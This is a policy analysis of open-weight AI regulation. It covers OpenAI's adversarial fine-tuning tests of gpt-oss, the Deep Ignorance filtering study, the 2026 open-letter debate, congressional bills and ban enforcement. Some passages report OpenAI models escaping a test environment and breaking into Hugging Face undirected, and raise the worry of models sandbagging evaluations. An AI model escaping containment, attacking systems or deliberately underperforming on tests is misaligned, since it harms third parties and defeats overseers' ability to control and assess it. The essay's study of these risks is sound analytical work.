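OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, after testing how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further to improve its performance in biology and cybersecurity.

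The first step alone showed why testers need to modify a model to measure its knowledge. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%.

OpenAI's internal policy sets a threshold called "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports mixed results. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, every model tested beat a strong individual expert's score of 63%, though not the experts' consensus score of 80%. But every model scored below the median expert's 42% on finding errors in published laboratory procedures.

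Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On professional-level hacking challenges it came within three percentage points of o3. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network without help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

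OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by comparing its fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models. At first it mainly used DeepSeek R1-0528, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better in tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, appeared while the work was under way. OpenAI found them competitive with its fine-tuned model and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This supports the argument about substitutes, but it also means that other developers' releases made OpenAI's own release look safer. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each adding little, could still reach a dangerous level, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

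The researchers did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more from gpt-oss than they did. Some scores were uncertain by several percentage points. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. It asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, but it did not release the fine-tuned versions, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests exactly.

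The study is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that evaluations are immature, because OpenAI learned something useful from its tests. But OpenAI's task was fairly easy, since a closed model already judged to be below the threshold scored higher on almost every test. With uncertainties this large, the same tests would provide little information about a model close to the threshold, where a legal limit would matter most. The tests were also expensive, so Mozilla's concern about small projects would be justified if a law required every developer to test against such a well-funded attacker.

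### Removing dangerous knowledge before training: "Deep Ignorance"

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI had roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology. In the same month, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported the effects of far more thorough filtering. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI came up with the original idea.

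O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, first removing documents related to biological threats from the training data of some models. Their software searched each document for suspicious terms, and in some versions a second program checked the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about the target subjects, with no measurable loss in their other abilities.

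The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, and these tend to fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes). That was more than ten times better than the safeguards the researchers used for comparison.

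They cautioned that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more, so the attacker's harder task may be obtaining good data. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Another safeguard reduced that problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information at once. The models were small and less capable than other open models of their size, so the results may not carry over to the most powerful systems.

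O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in WMDP-Bio, the widely used multiple-choice test with which they measured knowledge related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and created a second version in which the model never sees the options together. Hugging Face had drawn its examples of unreliable tests mostly from bias and general performance, and this result showed the same kind of flaw in a standard test of dangerous knowledge. A regulator that relied on the original score could have mistaken successful guessing for such knowledge.

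But the researchers found the flaw and reduced it, and they needed the improved tests to show that filtering worked. A developer that offered filtering as a reason to allow a release would need such tests too. So the study supports Hugging Face's complaint about existing evaluations, but gives little support for abandoning evaluations.

Filtering also offers developers an alternative to keeping a model's weights private, at least where the danger comes from specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that it would work for general tendencies such as producing abusive text, and they did not test it on hacking skills. Filtering also has to happen before training, so if a finished model failed a safety test, it could help only if the developer trained a new one.

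## 2026: stronger models and a renewed dispute over restrictions

NTIA's 2024 advice left the US government free to restrict open weights later. By July 2026, speculation was growing that the Trump administration would restrict them, partly for national security and partly to curb the popularity of Chinese models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*).

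### Why restriction returned to the agenda

Open models had become much stronger and were not far behind the best closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, and says the overall gap is narrowing. Withers had expected it to widen. Most of the capable open models were Chinese. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that independent measures placed one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, within one generation of the most advanced American models. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July.

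A short lag weakens NTIA's plan to use the time before open models catch up, because four to seven months gives officials little time to confirm a result, choose a response and put it into force. But it also strengthens the argument about substitutes, because attackers may not have to wait long for a foreign equivalent.

The government had meanwhile begun to influence the release of closed models without any new law. At officials' request, OpenAI limited the launch of one model to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, saw this as formalising a practice of government approval. Staged launches like these require hosted access.

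### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed internal test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, no OpenAI employee had directed them to do this, and nobody at the company knew about it for several days.

Hugging Face said that a closed model refused to help it respond to the intrusion, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The best closed models generally refuse cybersecurity requests, partly because the White House fears that such help would strengthen foreign attackers. Accounts differ on how much the open model contributed. Perrigo writes that Hugging Face could not have detected the intrusion without it. *Openness as Antidote*, an article from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, says the model helped the company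 analyse and contain the intrusion.

People concerned about AI risk worried that if the next open models soon matched the ones that broke into Hugging Face, anyone could download the same abilities. Advocates of openness focused on defence. The chipmaker Nvidia led dozens of companies in forming an alliance to build open cybersecurity tools, and said the incident showed that defenders need advanced AI they can adapt and run on their own infrastructure.

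A limit on releasing weights would not have prevented the break-in, because the attackers were closed models run by their own developer. The incident also doesn't show that defenders need the most capable open models. The model Hugging Face used was already public, and a limit that applied only to stronger models would have left it available. A ban on the leading Chinese models might have made it unavailable, and Axios reported on 20 July that the administration was considering one. Closed developers could also give verified defenders versions of their models that refuse fewer requests, though the victim of an attack may not have time to apply for access.

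### The open letter of 24 July

Technology companies responded to the talk of restrictions with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it, while Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, credits Nvidia. Nvidia's copy of the letter (2026) lists 25 original signatories, including Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta, IBM and Palantir. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Microsoft's copy (2026) lists EleutherAI as a signatory but not the Open Source Initiative.

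The signatories concede more than those of Mozilla's 2023 statement did. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose a prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI and that defenders therefore need models with comparable capabilities to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

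The argument about defenders is fairly strong in cybersecurity, where a company can use a model to find a flaw and patch it before anyone exploits it. It is weaker for biological weapons. A model that helps someone make a pathogen may also help researchers design a vaccine, but producing and distributing the vaccine would take much longer than copying the model's instructions.

Much of the letter is about economic benefits, such as cheaper access for start-ups, more competition and less dependence on a single supplier. A narrow limit would preserve most of these. The signatories themselves recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised models everywhere else. They also ask officials not to confuse distillation (training one model on another's outputs) with misappropriation. Distillation can pass abilities from a closed model to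 an open one, so it may partly explain why the lag is short.

The signatories list rigorous evaluation and red-teaming among the benefits of openness, ask the government to invest in evaluation frameworks, and never call evaluations immature. But they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A test can demonstrate a capability before release, while harm from public weights appears only after release, when it is too late to withhold them. If the signatories mean the phrase strictly, no test result could justify withholding a model. They may mean it more loosely, since they object only to "premature" restrictions, but they don't explain when a restriction would no longer be premature.

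Anthropic was the only one of the three leading American laboratories that did not sign the letter, as OpenAI and Google signed after it was first published. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he had never advocated a ban on open weights and would not support one. He wanted the government to test every model, open or closed, above a certain capability level before release. He wrote that whether open models pose more risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Masnick replied that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, wanted to ban everything that makes such models good.

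Amodei's rule would formally treat open and closed models alike, but it would be harder for open models to pass. A hosted model could pass partly because of its developer's safeguards, which an open-weight model could not rely on. This reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also benefit companies that sell only hosted access, which is a good reason to have someone independent choose the tests and the threshold.

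### Mozilla's framework of August 2026

On 20 August, Mark Surman used Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* to present a framework for describing openness. The framework came from a paper he wrote with many co-authors for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The work began in 2024, when Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. Columbia IGP lists Yann LeCun and collaborators from the Open Source Initiative among the co-authors.

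The framework separates an AI system into parts, such as data, code, weights and documentation, and treats each as open to some degree. It sets no minimum standard of openness. A developer might publish a model's weights but keep the training data private, or publish code but reveal little about how it evaluated the model. *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, by François and colleagues, explains that definitions of open-source software do not easily apply to AI, and that people need common terms before they can agree on norms and benchmarks.

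Surman places most of the safeguards around the model. He argues that nobody can assess safety from the model alone, because the risk also depends on where people deploy it, how they moderate its use and who oversees it. Testing has a modest role in his account. He treats documenting evaluations as one form of openness and describes no test that a model must pass before release. He says the framework deliberately prescribes no correct level of openness and leaves people to weigh the trade-offs case by case.

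This is close to Mozilla's position in 2024, when it asked NIST to describe "gradients of access" and wanted policy to focus more on applications than on models. It does not provide the "minimum criteria of responsible release" that Surman had been willing to accept in 2023. In August 2026 he was still asking where the guardrails should be and who should set them.

Judging safety by the whole system works best when somebody controls that system, as a hospital does when it tests a model together with its own filters and staff procedures. A developer who publishes weights doesn't control what others build with them, so the system that matters most for a release decision is the most dangerous one somebody is likely to build. OpenAI had tried to approximate such a system with gpt-oss.

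The framework would count a gated model as partly open, even though such a model does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. A legislator who wanted to exempt "open" models from a safety rule would therefore have to choose between the framework and the definition.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

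| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |

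Hashim and colleagues do not discuss how the proposals would treat open weights, but the same power can affect open and hosted models very differently. Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The developer of a hosted model could obey such an order by switching off the service, but officials would need to act before open weights are published. The SAFE AI draft would let them do so, because evaluators would test models before any deployment, even within the company.

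Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. If open models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, open equivalents of the closed models of late 2026 will be public long before most of the measures start. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If this liability covered copies that other people had downloaded, it could discourage open release more than any test.

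The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, had a weaker mechanism. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have had to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when they deployed it. A report published at the same time as the weights comes too late to prevent their release. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that only "very large" developers, roughly five companies, would have needed continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation. That would have met Mozilla's concern about the burden on small projects, but a smaller company's model can be just as dangerous once its weights are public.

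Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could restrict open weights without any safety test. Introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on 23 July, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Developers cannot do that to copies on other people's machines, so unless lawmakers made an exception, the requirement could rule out open release of any model it covered.

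Mozilla's and Hugging Face's earlier objections vary in how well they apply to these proposals. Mozilla's 2023 warning about licences applies most to the MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. Hugging Face's distrust of tests that developers run on their own models has less force here, because all three proposals rely on outside testers. Hugging Face's complaint that evaluations are too immature applies to all three.

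### Are the tests ready?

Some supporters of mandatory testing agree that the tests are not ready. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of licensing private verifiers, starts from the claim that the necessary tests "don't exist yet". Testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have tested enough to call it safe. Hugging Face had concluded from a similar premise that evaluations should not yet govern models. The article instead concludes that the government should create a market for testing now, because the best independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The two views are compatible if early results inform regulators and only later ones can block a release.

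Testers also need enough staff. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if the centre could keep up with every new frontier model. If a developer released open weights after a missed deadline, a later evaluation could not undo the release.

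The break-in at Hugging Face is also evidence that a reassuring test result for one generation of models is of little use in judging the next. In the gpt-oss tests of August 2025, no model could complete a simulated network attack without help. Less than a year later, newer OpenAI models broke into a real company without anyone directing them to. OpenAI also did not notice for days what its models were doing during its own tests, which supports Hugging Face's preference for outside checks.

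In July the models did more than their testers intended, which at least made the danger visible. A model that recognised a test and deliberately underperformed, as MIRI had feared, would be a worse problem for a release rule. Fine-tuning such a model to bring out its full abilities offers some protection, but a low score afterwards could still mean that the fine-tuning had failed.

### Could a government enforce a ban?

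Even a good safety evaluation achieves little if developers can ignore the result. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Whether a ban is feasible depends largely on what it forbids. The government could fairly easily stop an American company from publishing a new model, because the company has assets to lose and still holds the only copies.

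Weights that a foreign company has already published are much harder to control. Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3 since July. The government could order platforms to remove it and cloud companies not to run it, but copies would remain on private machines, and people could share them directly. Such a ban would restrict criminals less than law-abiding businesses, including defenders in Hugging Face's position.

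In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing hardware is one possible chokepoint. Hedlin notes that some open models need specialised hardware, but others are small enough to run on a personal device, where hardware controls would have little effect.

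Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. If China also limited publication, American advocates could rely less on the argument that an equivalent model will appear anyway.

An American limit on releasing weights might also face a constitutional challenge, as the joint letter of March 2024 warned. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless. If those protections let developers contest the refusal of a license in court, regulators would have to defend the tests behind it, and developers could cite the weaknesses that Hugging Face described in 2024.
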